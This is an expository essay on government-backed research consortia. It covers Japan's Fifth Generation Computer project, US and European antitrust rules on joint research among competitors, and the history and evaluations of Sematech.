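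In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) believed that hundreds of young researchers in companies and universities had learned the latest methods through ICOT. Like Tick's, this is an observer's judgment, and nobody seems to have compared the secondees with similar engineers who were not sent to ICOT.

### Why the firms held back

MITI had planned for the firms to match its spending, but it ended up covering the entire budget, and it even paid for the researchers the firms sent. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. That was nearly twice what the government had put into the VLSI project, though over 11 years instead of four.

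Ray reports that ICOT spent a substantial part of its budget on research contracts with the participating firms. If consortium members are expected to pay for the research they share, the firms were more like contractors who also lent staff than members of a consortium.

The firms were reluctant because a reasoning computer had no obvious customers and they risked very little by ignoring it, whereas a firm that stayed out of the VLSI project risked falling behind within a few years. Ray cites a study by Cusumano which found that only the company that agreed to make the hardware showed any enthusiasm. Cusumano thought some firms might also have been uneasy about a central laboratory, but that the risk and the lack of a product mattered more.

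Because the research was far from the market, the firms had few secrets in logic programming to protect, which had made a joint laboratory easier to set up. But firms with no secrets in a field usually have no business in it either, and so no managers waiting to use the results.

ICOT met its targets for the first stage, but after that its research moved further from what the firms were developing for sale. According to a critical article in *Nature* that Ray quotes, neural networks and other kinds of parallel computer looked more promising by the mid-1980s, but MITI could not change course because it had told the finance ministry it would build a machine with a thousand processors.

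NEC was officially a keen member, but its equipment at the 1992 exhibition did not carry its logo. Ray repeats a *Nikkei Business* report that the company wanted to avoid public association with the project. NEC had earlier sold an airline crew scheduling system that came out of its ICOT work, but this used conventional technology from the first stage. Tech Monitor reported that most of the firms built one-off prototypes and never put them into production. The 512-processor and 256-processor machines are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

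### The evaluations of 1992

At the June 1992 conference, foreign computer scientists gave MITI mostly friendly views of the project. Shapiro (1992) compared the meeting to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended, with one member of the "Logic Programming Mafia" after another praising ICOT and asking for it to be extended. Shapiro was a member himself, and his language, Concurrent Prolog, had influenced the design of GHC. Bibel admitted that his long sympathy for the project might bias him.

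Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than their criticisms. Bibel called the project an "outstanding success" as science because it had used one logical language for everything from the hardware to the applications. He also wrote that its economic impact was probably close to zero, though he thought it was too early to apply that test to basic research. Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technical goals. But he and others had hoped it would prove logic programming better than other methods, and he thought it had shown only that the approach was practical. He blamed this partly on ICOT's researchers choosing and writing the applications themselves, because people who needed such programs for their work would have given the technology a harder test.

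The evaluators' most damaging complaint was that most of ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's machines, so outside researchers could not use it, find its faults or build on it. There was a version of KL1 for Unix, the operating system common in universities, but it was suitable only for learning the language and could not run the large programs. ICOT lent or gave some of its machines to other institutions, but Haridi and Sundström report that these were not used effectively. MITI released the software free of charge in 1992, which they thought should have happened sooner.

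Special hardware had been a reasonable choice in 1982, when, as Haridi and Sundström recall, there was a worldwide trend towards dedicated machines for AI. But general-purpose processors sold in large numbers and improved every year. By the time a specialized machine was ready, ordinary ones could be fast enough to make up for their less suitable design. Bibel conceded this, although he still expected specialized machines to win eventually. Tick noted that one could accuse ICOT of trying "naively" to leap over the new general-purpose microprocessors. He added that the PIMs had given Japanese firms some experience in designing processors, but that the firms could presumably have gained it from building a more conventional machine.

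Several evaluators also objected to the fixed ten-year plan. Haridi and Sundström called it "counter-creative". They wanted MITI to fund one stage at a time and set the next stage's goals based on what researchers had learned at ICOT and elsewhere. In their view, ICOT advanced the field for about seven years and then spent the last four mostly building the prototypes it had promised.

The evaluators disagreed about what should come next. Shapiro suggested about 50 research grants for outside groups that wanted to use the software. The grants would have totaled 500 million yen a year, about a tenth of the project's average annual budget. Tick preferred a permanent national institute of computer science that would accept trainees from companies. He doubted that anyone would campaign for it, because it was not in the interest of any single company, university or government laboratory.

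MITI chose a smaller step, a two-year project to move the software onto ordinary Unix machines. ICOT published a Japanese-language newsletter to spread the results, although the original project had aimed to benefit researchers around the world. The work ended in March 1995.

### Was it meant to make money?

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that critics have judged the project by the wrong standard. They argue that MITI's goal was to fund basic research that would benefit the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that the project succeeded by that measure. They also credit it with starting research that continued without government money. MITI's own research institute had published a version of the study a year earlier, so their argument was close to the ministry's defence of itself.

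The reply is partly right. Furukawa's history describes a deliberate move away from catching up, and MITI invited foreign institutions to take part from the start, although the project ended up all Japanese. But according to Ray, planners had also presented the machines as a remedy for slow software development and unproductive office work in the 1990s. MITI expected firms to pay half the cost, so it must have thought the results would be worth something to them. After the firms declined to pay, the goal of pure science became easier to defend.

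Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, asked whether the usual reasons for joint research applied to ICOT. They concluded that one of these, combining firms' different skills, may have mattered less than in earlier Japanese consortia such as the VLSI project, which makes sense if none of the eight firms knew much about the subject. They found a better case for ICOT in Japan's labour market, because a temporary institute staffed by secondees was an effective way around researchers' low mobility. They considered the spillover of new knowledge the project's most important result, but doubted that it could be a model for others.

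Those spillovers may have justified the subsidy, though no one has estimated their value. However, a less expensive project could have produced the same skills and contacts, since training 184 researchers did not require building five models of a specialized computer.

The project's influence abroad was mainly on how governments organised research, and had little to do with logic programming. Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed its announcement, and Bibel lists the American consortium MCC among the consequences. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credits it with making precompetitive joint research the standard form of government-funded research in Europe, where companies and universities had previously had little contact. Britain's Alvey programme had a similar result to ICOT's. Its evaluators, who included Ray, found that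 it had built strong networks between researchers, while British firms lost market share and some of the largest came under foreign ownership.

The researchers whom companies lent to ICOT returned with parallel programming skills and contacts at rival firms, but they did not decide what their employers would sell. By 1992 ordinary processors were getting faster every year and customers were not asking for machines built for logic programming, so the firms had no reason to adopt the design their staff had spent a decade developing.

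MITI's next programme in the field, Real World Computing, avoided committing to one design. It would try several approaches and review them partway through before choosing which to develop. Its director said there were no plans to build even a prototype computer. Ray reports that MITI expected to pay about 90 percent of the cost.

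## How antitrust law came to allow joint research among competitors

Japan's government invited rival firms to pool research and paid much of the cost. In 1980, American firms that wanted to pool research with rivals first had to ask their lawyers whether a competitor, a customer or the Justice Department might sue.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, bans agreements between separate firms that restrain trade. Some of these agreements are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without asking whether they do any good. Price fixing between competitors is the standard example. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They usually applied the rule of reason to joint research, but no statute required them to, and a court might have seen a laboratory shared by an industry's largest firms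 as a cartel.

Losing such a case was expensive because a successful private plaintiff recovers three times its loss, known as treble damages, plus legal costs. A supplier that lost $40 million could win $120 million and collect all of it from any one member of the consortium.

### The carmakers' pollution agreement

American carmakers had already shown how joint research could hide an agreement to limit competition. In 1955 they signed a cross-licence covering devices that reduce air pollution from cars, and agreed to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. According to the federal district court in Los Angeles in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they also agreed that none would announce a new device or offer it to the public without the others' consent.

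In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of delaying pollution controls. Its main example was a part that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onward, but the government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Time reported that the government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work the government wanted.

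A pollution-control device raised the price of a car and did little for the buyer, so each company had reason to wait. But waiting alone was risky because a rival that fitted the device would prove to regulators that it worked, and the alleged agreement removed that risk.

The two sides settled the case in the autumn of 1969, before it went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Several states, counties and cities tried to block the settlement because they could have used a judgment against the carmakers in their own claims for treble damages, but the court rejected their attempt. More than 30 further lawsuits followed, and an appeals court rejected the claims for damages. In 1973 the district court dismissed what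 remained. It held that antitrust law could restore competition but not force the companies to refit old cars, and it noted that the cross-licence itself was legal.

Besides restricting the alleged delay, the settlement prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). This would have made serious joint research very difficult. The court relaxed these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The carmakers still could not agree to delay installing emission-control devices, but they could carry out lawful joint research on them.

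### MCC lobbies Congress

In 1982 William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data, began recruiting other American firms for a research consortium. The consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), started work in Austin, Texas, in 1983 under Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. Its dozen or so members chose which of its programmes to pay for.

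The Justice Department told the founders that it did not plan to challenge MCC's formation. But the department could change its mind and had no power to stop a private lawsuit, so Norris and Inman pressed Congress for a law that would reduce the risk. Japan's example helped their case. According to Miyata (1999), in *The Case Study of Research Consortia in the U. S. Electronics Industry*, Americans had become interested in research consortia because they believed that Japan's industrial policy relied on them.

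The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* summarizes the wider debate over joint ventures. Supporters pointed to the shared costs and skills, while opponents said cooperation would weaken the competition that drives innovation. Congress mostly sided with the supporters and passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984. MCC notified the authorities under the new law that December.

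However, the law could not make firms want to pool research. Miyata found that members of MCC and Sematech were unwilling to support long-term work on radically new products, even when they shared the costs and risks, unless foreign competitors seriously threatened them.

### What the 1984 Act changed

The Act covers theory, experiments, basic engineering techniques, prototypes and the exchange of research information. Congress did not require the research to be far from commercial use. The partners can run a shared laboratory, keep its results to themselves, and patent and license what they invent.

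Under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, courts must judge a research venture of this kind by the rule of reason and may not treat it as illegal per se. They must consider the venture's effect on competition, including competition in research. A laboratory that takes in every firm working on a problem can therefore be illegal even if it has no effect on today's prices. This part of the Act applies whether or not the firms notify anyone.

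If the partners in a research consortium have notified the authorities, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, with interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. Suppose a firm expects to save $4 million by joining a consortium but sees a 5 percent chance of having to pay for a $40 million loss. Under treble damages, its expected cost is $6 million, so it should stay out. Notification reduces that to $2 million, before interest and legal costs, which makes joining worthwhile.

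A plaintiff that wins can recover its legal fees, but the research partners can recover theirs only if they win and the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This gives competitors some reason not to file nuisance suits.

Partners in a joint research venture have 90 days from signing their agreement to tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who they are and what they plan to do. They must also report any change in membership within 90 days. Within 30 days of receiving the initial filing, one of the agencies publishes the members' names and a general description of the research. The rest of the filing stays confidential.

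The agencies do not rule on whether a notified venture is legal, and they can still sue to stop it. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so firms that describe their plans too narrowly risk losing that protection for some of their work.

The Act does not protect partners who exchange information about prices, costs, sales, profits or marketing unless the research reasonably requires it. Nor does it protect agreements that restrict what any partner makes or sells. It protects limits on the partners' other research only where they are reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets.

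This last exclusion affects how much a consortium can slow its members down. Partners can agree to drop a project in their joint laboratory, and a court would judge that decision under the rule of reason. If they also promise to drop it in their own laboratories, the Act will usually not cover that promise.

### Joint factories and standards bodies

The 1984 Act did not cover joint manufacturing. Chip companies that developed a process together could build a prototype, but the Act did not protect a shared factory. Congress extended the protection to joint production in the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993. It noted that firms might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation, so it evidently thought that part of the problem was firms' fear of the law rather than the law itself.

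The extension to joint production was partly industrial policy. A joint factory qualifies for single damages only if its main facilities are in the United States and its owners come from countries that treat American firms equally well in joint production. An existing factory qualifies only if the partners use it for a new product or technology. The partners may divide the output, but the Act does not protect them if they jointly set customer prices or divide up the market.

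Legal protection may have mattered less here than commercial rivalry. US Memories, a plan for American firms to make memory chips together, collapsed in 1990, before the extension passed. Miyata concludes from its failure that firms do not want to cooperate on work too close to their marketing strategies or factory know-how.

In 2004 Congress extended the same protections to organisations that write technical standards, such as the shape of a plug or the format of a file. The current text of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires these bodies to be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protections cover the organisations but not the companies that send people to their meetings. Firms that use a standards committee to keep out a competitor can still face treble damages.

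### Two rivals and a delayed product

Suppose two makers of home batteries set up a joint laboratory to develop a fire-resistant casing, and notify the authorities on time. The laboratory succeeds, but both companies still have warehouses full of the old model, so they agree not to sell the safer battery for two years.

| What the companies do | Does the Act cover it? | How a court judges it | What a winning plaintiff recovers |
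|---|---|---|---|
| Run experiments together and patent the results | Yes | Rule of reason | Its actual loss, with interest |
| Exchange test data that the project needs | Yes | Rule of reason | Its actual loss, with interest |
| Exchange sales forecasts that the project does not need | No | Ordinary antitrust law | Three times its loss |
| Agree to delay the safer battery | No | Ordinary antitrust law, perhaps as illegal per se | Three times its loss |

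If a supplier proves that the laboratory itself illegally cost it $10 million, it recovers $10 million plus interest and legal costs. If customers prove that the delay cost them $30 million, they recover $90 million plus legal costs, because the laboratory's notification does not cover the delay. The laboratory keeps its own protection despite the delay.

The companies would probably argue that the delay was part of their collaboration. American courts condemn a "naked" restriction outright but weigh one that a genuine collaboration reasonably needs, as Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains. A promise to keep the casing's design secret until the partners had filed a patent would easily qualify, but waiting to clear the warehouses does nothing for the research. Even if a court agreed to weigh the delay, customers who won could still claim treble damages, because the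 Act does not cover agreements about what each partner sells.

Either company could have decided on its own to wait, but it would have risked losing customers to the other, and the agreement removed that pressure.

### The European approach

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those whose benefits are large enough and reach consumers. Since 1985, a "block exemption" has made research agreements lawful in advance if they meet certain conditions. The current version took effect in July 2023. To qualify, competitors must have a combined share of no more than 25 percent of the relevant market, and all partners must have full access to the final results.

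The American Act has no limit on market share, but it offers only a fairer test and lower damages. The European exemption gives more certainty to groups of firms with a smaller market share. Groups with a larger share can still cooperate if they can justify their agreement. Europe is also stricter about abuses. If the partners use a research agreement to fix prices or, with some exceptions, to limit output, the whole agreement loses the exemption, whereas in the United States the battery makers' joint laboratory would keep its protection.

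In July 2021, the European Commission punished German carmakers for an agreement much like the one American carmakers had been accused of in 1969. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should go between refills. Each then knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

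The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based solely on an agreement to limit technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. The Commission told the companies that it had no concerns about their common design for the AdBlue filler neck, discussions of AdBlue quality standards, or joint work on dosing software.

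European plaintiffs recover only their actual losses, but those losses can far exceed a fine. In 2020 the Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. Mondaq reports that by mid-2026 sellers were claiming more than €10 billion.

### American guidance since 2024

The 1984 Act and its extensions remain in force, but firms no longer have the guidelines, published in 2000, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained how they would apply the rule of reason. They included "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One covered partners with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Another covered research ventures that faced at least three comparable, independent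 research efforts.

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, after the FTC voted 3 to 2. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the agencies thought the guidelines failed to account for newer technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms, and that their safe harbours might have no basis in the statutes. The Justice Department said the guidelines also relied on several older ones that were no longer in effect. The agencies published no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions.

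In February 2026, under a new administration, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, claimed that his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", in a statement that the Justice Department published with the request. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, when several antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked them to restore the safe harbours.

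Firms can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. They describe the proposal, identify the participants and their importance in the market, and provide whatever else the department requests. The department then says whether it currently intends to sue, or declines to give a view. It issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, usually within three to six months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). The programme then lapsed until July 8, 2026, when a department official, Dina Kallay, invited companies to apply again. Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages may make replies slower.

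A letter and a notification under the 1984 Act protect firms from different risks, so firms planning a joint laboratory can use both. The letter gives the department's view of whether a plan is legal, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, or reduce the damages plaintiffs can recover. The notification limits those damages but does not tell firms whether the department considers the plan legal. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred official guidance like the department's letters over an antitrust exemption for AI labs that agree to slow down.

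The department can withdraw a favourable letter. On August 5, 2026, four weeks after reopening the programme, it withdrew one that it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. It pointed out that a letter states only the department's intentions on the date it is issued, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026). The letter had stood for 39 years, much longer than most research consortia last.

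## Sematech with federal money, 1987 to 1996

A glut of memory chips in 1985 drove DRAM prices down sharply, and one American chipmaker after another stopped making DRAM. By 1986 only two American companies, Micron and Texas Instruments, still made it for sale. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), an attack on Sematech by a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters, puts the American share of the 1986 market at less than 10 percent and the Japanese share at more than 80 percent. Ten years earlier American firms had supplied almost the whole market. These figures leave out IBM and AT&T, which made chips for their own equipment, and IBM was still the world's largest DRAM producer.

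DRAM is fairly simple to design but very hard to make cheaply. Chipmakers therefore used it to learn how to print finer lines, and applied what they learned to their other chips. Many people in the industry believed that a firm without a memory business would soon fall behind in everything else.

### From trade complaint to consortium

The chipmakers first asked Washington to restrain their competitors. The US government accused Japanese firms of selling below cost and threatened duties of up to 108 percent. Japan settled in July 1986 by accepting minimum prices for its chips and a target of 20 percent for foreign suppliers' share of its home market. MITI also pressed Japanese firms to produce less DRAM.

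That September, the chipmakers' trade association set up a task force to plan a research consortium. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, strengthened the case in February 1987 with a comparison of 25 chip products and processes. Japan led in 12, the United States led in five, and the two were about level in the other eight, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The board recommended spending $200 million a year for five years on a manufacturing institute. Its panel included people from companies about to join Sematech, so the advice was not independent. Congress agreed in December 1987 to pay half that amount, and later extended the funding, which ended in 1996.

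Some planners had wanted the consortium to make and sell DRAM. The remaining American DRAM makers did not want another competitor, and IBM feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The firms settled on research that each could use in its own factories.

In *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1987) wrote that chipmakers were neglecting manufacturing research. They spent about $2 billion a year on research, but only 10 to 15 percent of it on manufacturing, because rivals could copy a better manufacturing method more easily than a proprietary chip design. Webre expected Sematech to improve American chip manufacturing but doubted that it could restore American firms' market share of the 1970s, since Japanese firms would continue to improve and other countries would enter the industry.

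### Dues, votes and borrowed engineers

The 14 members had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. They included Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, which sold chips, and computer makers such as IBM and Digital Equipment, which used them. Sematech did not admit foreign-owned firms. *SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, reports that it turned away NEC, which had an American factory. Irwin and Klenow report that it also refused Hitachi's American subsidiary.

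Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Computer makers could instead pay based on the value of the chips they bought. Because of the limits, firms with chip sales under $100 million paid more than 1 percent, while those with sales over $1.5 billion paid less.

| Annual chip sales | Annual dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
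| $20 million | $1 million | 5 percent |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1 percent |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1 percent |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3 percent |

Every member had one vote on the board, whatever it paid. Members promised four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A firm that joined late owed dues for all the years it had missed, so it could not save money by waiting to see whether the research succeeded.

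The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid the federal share. Public money could cover no more than half the cost of the research, and an accountant had to certify the members' payments before DARPA released its own. DARPA's representative sat on the board without a vote. Sematech's members wrote their own research plan, whereas MITI had imposed a target on the VLSI project that its firms thought too distant. A Sematech executive told GAO that DARPA had not pushed for more military research.

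In 1991 Sematech had 716 staff, including 219 secondees from the member companies, who usually stayed for two years. Secondees made up almost 60 percent of the technical staff. Companies that paid more could generally send more people, and in 1989 the number ranged from three to 27 per company. Sematech promised not to hire a secondee permanently without the employer's consent, which made it safer for a company to lend a good engineer. One senior secondee said his company screened seven applicants for each one it put forward.

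Sematech initially licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, and after that to other American firms for a small royalty. A supplier that developed a machine with Sematech's money could sell it only to members for the first year. Sematech later dropped the two-year rule. In 1991 it also let suppliers sell to anyone as soon as a machine was ready, but members could still order first, which Irwin and Klenow estimate put them six to nine months ahead.

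### The factory in Austin

Sematech invited the states to compete for its factory and chose Austin, Texas, where the state university provided land and buildings. The factory opened in November 1988. Sematech planned to make experimental chips there with lines 0.8 microns wide, then 0.5 and finally 0.35, and to pass each process on to its members.

IBM contributed its process for a four-megabit DRAM, and AT&T contributed one for a faster type of memory chip. With this help, the factory reached line widths of 0.8 microns in 1989. This first success mostly repeated what IBM and AT&T could already do. *Reason* objects that private companies had sold chips with lines that fine since 1986, but Webre wrote in September 1987 that only the most advanced DRAMs had reached that size and that nobody was yet mass-producing them.

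Sematech's factory also had trouble learning to make chips well because it sold nothing. Chipmakers find and remove the causes of defects by producing in volume, and a common estimate was that costs fell by about 30 percent each time a firm's total output doubled. Sematech had no reason to produce on that scale. T. J. Rodgers, president of the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, called the plan to learn without manufacturing "preposterous".

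Secrecy was another obstacle. At least one member had told its engineer not to talk, and the gifts from IBM and AT&T did not oblige any member to share its next process. Under its plan for 1993 to 1997, Sematech would develop individual steps and general methods for members to fit into their own proprietary processes, but not complete recipes.

But the official account gives a different reason for abandoning the first plan. Early in 1989, Sematech asked its members where they would buy the machines for their most advanced factories, and found that less than 40 percent would come from American suppliers. It concluded that those suppliers would not survive without a major effort to help them. By 1989, four of the world's top five equipment suppliers were Japanese, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990). Secrecy probably made process research easier to give up, but Sematech changed its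 plan when it did because it feared losing American toolmakers. The change disappointed LSI Logic and Harris, which had joined for help with manufacturing methods.

Under the original plan, Sematech would have spent more than 80 percent of its budget in-house. In 1991 about 48 percent went to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. The factory became a place to test machines and used only about 60 percent of its capacity. Changing course left Sematech with equipment it no longer needed. It had paid $500,000 for a memory tester in May 1989 and sold it in 1991 for $105,000 after its members and DARPA declined to make an offer.

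### Why machines were easier to share

Economists call cooperation between rivals horizontal, and cooperation between a firm and its suppliers or customers vertical. Sematech's second plan was still partly horizontal, because 14 rivals had to agree on what to ask of their suppliers. They found this easier because they all bought the same kinds of machine. A chipmaker can tell a supplier that an etching machine breaks down every week without revealing its manufacturing process.

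The members discovered that they had often been hiding the same trade secrets from one another and struggling with the same faults. They adopted common tests for new machines and a common way to calculate a machine's full cost, including repairs and the wafers it spoiled. Texas Instruments found that spoiled wafers often cost far more than the machine. By one calculation, improvements to a machine that deposits tungsten on wafers saved over $2 million a year for each machine in full use.

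Suppliers benefited from fewer special requests. Silicon Valley Group, which made machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once to satisfy different customers. A Sematech team ranked them, and the top ten became the standard machine. This cut development time by nine months, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). No single chipmaker bought enough machines to impose such a standard on its suppliers.

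Vertical cooperation was difficult because suppliers needed customers outside the consortium. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, so American toolmakers could not catch up with Japanese ones unless they sold there. Rockwell, a member, pointed out that selling the best American machines to Japanese chipmakers would reduce any lead those machines gave the members.

### The lithography project

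Sematech spent $145 million on lithography, its largest research effort, between 1988 and 1992. This was about 15 percent of its total spending. It did most of the work with two American companies, GCA and a lithography division of Silicon Valley Group. GCA had dominated the market for steppers in the early 1980s, but by 1991 Japanese firms controlled more than 80 percent of it.

Sematech bought 14 of GCA's existing steppers and put them in factories belonging to IBM, Motorola, Advanced Micro Devices and National Semiconductor. A stepper that works in a laboratory may fail when it has to run all day, and Sematech's own factory did not produce enough chips to test for this. The four companies recorded how the machines performed and how well GCA supported them, and GCA used the data to develop a new model, the XLS. The companies could then buy the steppers they had tested at a price reduced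 for age. IBM bought all four of its machines for a total of $2.3 million, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two.

GAO reported in July 1992 that the new steppers from GCA and Silicon Valley Group had closed the technical gap with Japan. Digital Equipment chose GCA's XLS for a new factory that would make chips with 0.5-micron lines, and at least two other members bought a more advanced version to develop 0.35-micron processes. GCA's parent, General Signal, still shut the company down in 1993. Sematech could pay for a better stepper, but its members had no duty to buy enough of them to keep GCA in business.

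### The complaint from small chipmakers

In 1989 engineers from Cypress visited Westech, which made wafer-polishing machines, and noticed one in a back room that they were not allowed to see. Rodgers called Westech's president and got evasive answers. He found out why a year later, when he was an expert witness in a lawsuit over Sematech's claim that it was a charity and owed no local taxes. The court papers included a contract that barred Westech from selling the machine to anyone but Sematech's members for a year.

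Rodgers told Congress in July 1991 that Sematech was using public money to give large chipmakers an advantage over small ones. Sematech's spokesman, Buddy Price, replied that members were paying $100 million for new technology and so "should get the first chance to buy and use it". That was a fair defence of the members' half of the budget, but taxpayers, including Cypress, had paid for the other half. Sematech gave up the exclusive year in 1991, which removed the worst of the problem.

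Fewer firms would have paid dues without some advantage for members. The president of VLSI Research, which studies the chip industry, warned that Sematech would have free riders if outsiders received the same benefits. Sematech defended its dues, which the largest firms could most easily afford, by arguing that one vote per company and a cap on each member's dues kept the biggest members from dominating.

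Rodgers also objected to what members received for testing equipment. From one project, Intel got a $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 to install it and $1.2 million to evaluate it, which together equaled 23 percent of its dues for the year. Reason argues that such benefits reduced what members really paid and pushed the government's share above half. By the end of 1991, Sematech had spent $31.3 million on machines for members' factories, and the members had contributed $393 million. Treating all of the machines as a refund would reduce the members' contribution by about 8 percent, and including payments for installation and testing would reduce it further. In return, members had to run the machines in production and report the results.

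GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) includes interviews with executives of ten chipmakers outside the consortium, including Cypress. Most said they were too small to afford the minimum dues, and they had generally gained little or nothing from the research. Five of the ten nevertheless thought Sematech was helping at least moderately to make the American industry more competitive. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small firms access to part of the programme.

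### The official verdict in 1992

GAO concluded in September 1992 that Sematech had shown that a consortium of this kind could improve an industry's technology and use public money properly. It gave much of the credit to the members, whose senior executives chose the projects and followed their progress. It also found that Sematech had promised too much. The original goal was to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992, but U.S. industry was likely only to match Japan in equipment and still trail it in factory yields. GAO thought Sematech should have studied the suppliers' decline before building a complete production line, because a cheaper factory might have been enough. It also noted that nobody had set criteria for ending the subsidy.

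Thirteen of the 14 original members told GAO what they had gained. Six said they were at least breaking even on their contributions, and AT&T and Texas Instruments had broken even or better for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic had received less than they expected, and the other three gave no overall answer. NCR reported the most specific benefit, saying it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner.

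The members had reason to praise Sematech, since they were asking Congress to renew the subsidy. When DARPA proposed to cut its payment by $20 million a year, or less than $2 million per member, 10 of the 12 remaining members indicated that they would not pay more to make up the difference. They may have valued Sematech but preferred to spend any additional money in their own laboratories.

VLSI Research credited Sematech with improving American yields, which rose from 60 percent in 1987 to 84 percent in 1991. Japanese yields rose from 79 to 93 percent, so the gap narrowed from 19 percentage points to nine. Half of that improvement came in 1988, but Sematech's factory did not open until November of that year. American chipmakers were evidently improving their manufacturing before Sematech could have helped much.

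### Did Sematech cause the recovery?

American chipmakers stopped losing ground at about the time they founded Sematech. Reason reports that their share of the world market held at around 35 percent from 1987, after adjusting for exchange rates. Dataquest, a market research company, put their share at 34.9 percent in 1990 and 36.5 percent in 1991. The industry grew much stronger in the 1990s, and Flamm and Wang write that most people in it gave Sematech some of the credit. But GAO said in 1992 that it was unclear how much of the improvement was due to Sematech.

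The 1986 trade agreement began to work sooner. It helped American firms sell chips in Japan and stopped Japanese firms from undercutting them on price. But most American companies had already left the DRAM business, so higher DRAM prices did little for them. In 1988, when DRAM was scarce, the agreement gave Japanese chipmakers large profits and hurt American computer makers, which had to buy the chips.

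According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Irwin and Klenow thought a falling dollar, the trade agreement and the declining importance of memory chips explained the American chip industry's rebound better than Sematech did. VLSI Research found that by the early 1990s processing a wafer cost about the same in the United States and Japan, mainly because a stronger yen and higher costs for labour, land and finance had made Japanese production more expensive.

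The strongest rival explanation is the shift in sales from memory to logic chips, which include the microprocessors that run personal computers. American firms had 48 percent of the market for complex logic chips but only 23 percent for standard memory. In one year around 1990, sales of these logic chips rose by about 15 percent while memory sales fell by 17 percent, which left the logic market a third larger than the memory market. If American firms had kept the same share of each market, their combined share would still have risen from about 35 to 37 percent. That gain, which would have required no improvement in manufacturing, is larger than the one Dataquest reported for the whole industry between 1990 and 1991.

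Many of the fastest-growing American firms competed on design and did not own factories. Xilinx, for example, sold logic chips that customers could program, and had most of them made in Japan. Sematech's research did little for such companies. It was more useful to Intel, which made its own microprocessors and believed Sematech had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production.

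Korean competition in memory weakened Japan more than it helped the United States, because a DRAM customer who switched from a Japanese company to a Korean one reduced Japan's share without raising the American share. The higher prices under the trade agreement probably made it easier for Korean firms to enter. Japan's economic slump began in the early 1990s, too late to explain why American chipmakers stopped losing share in the late 1980s, but it may have made it harder for Japanese firms to pay for new factories.

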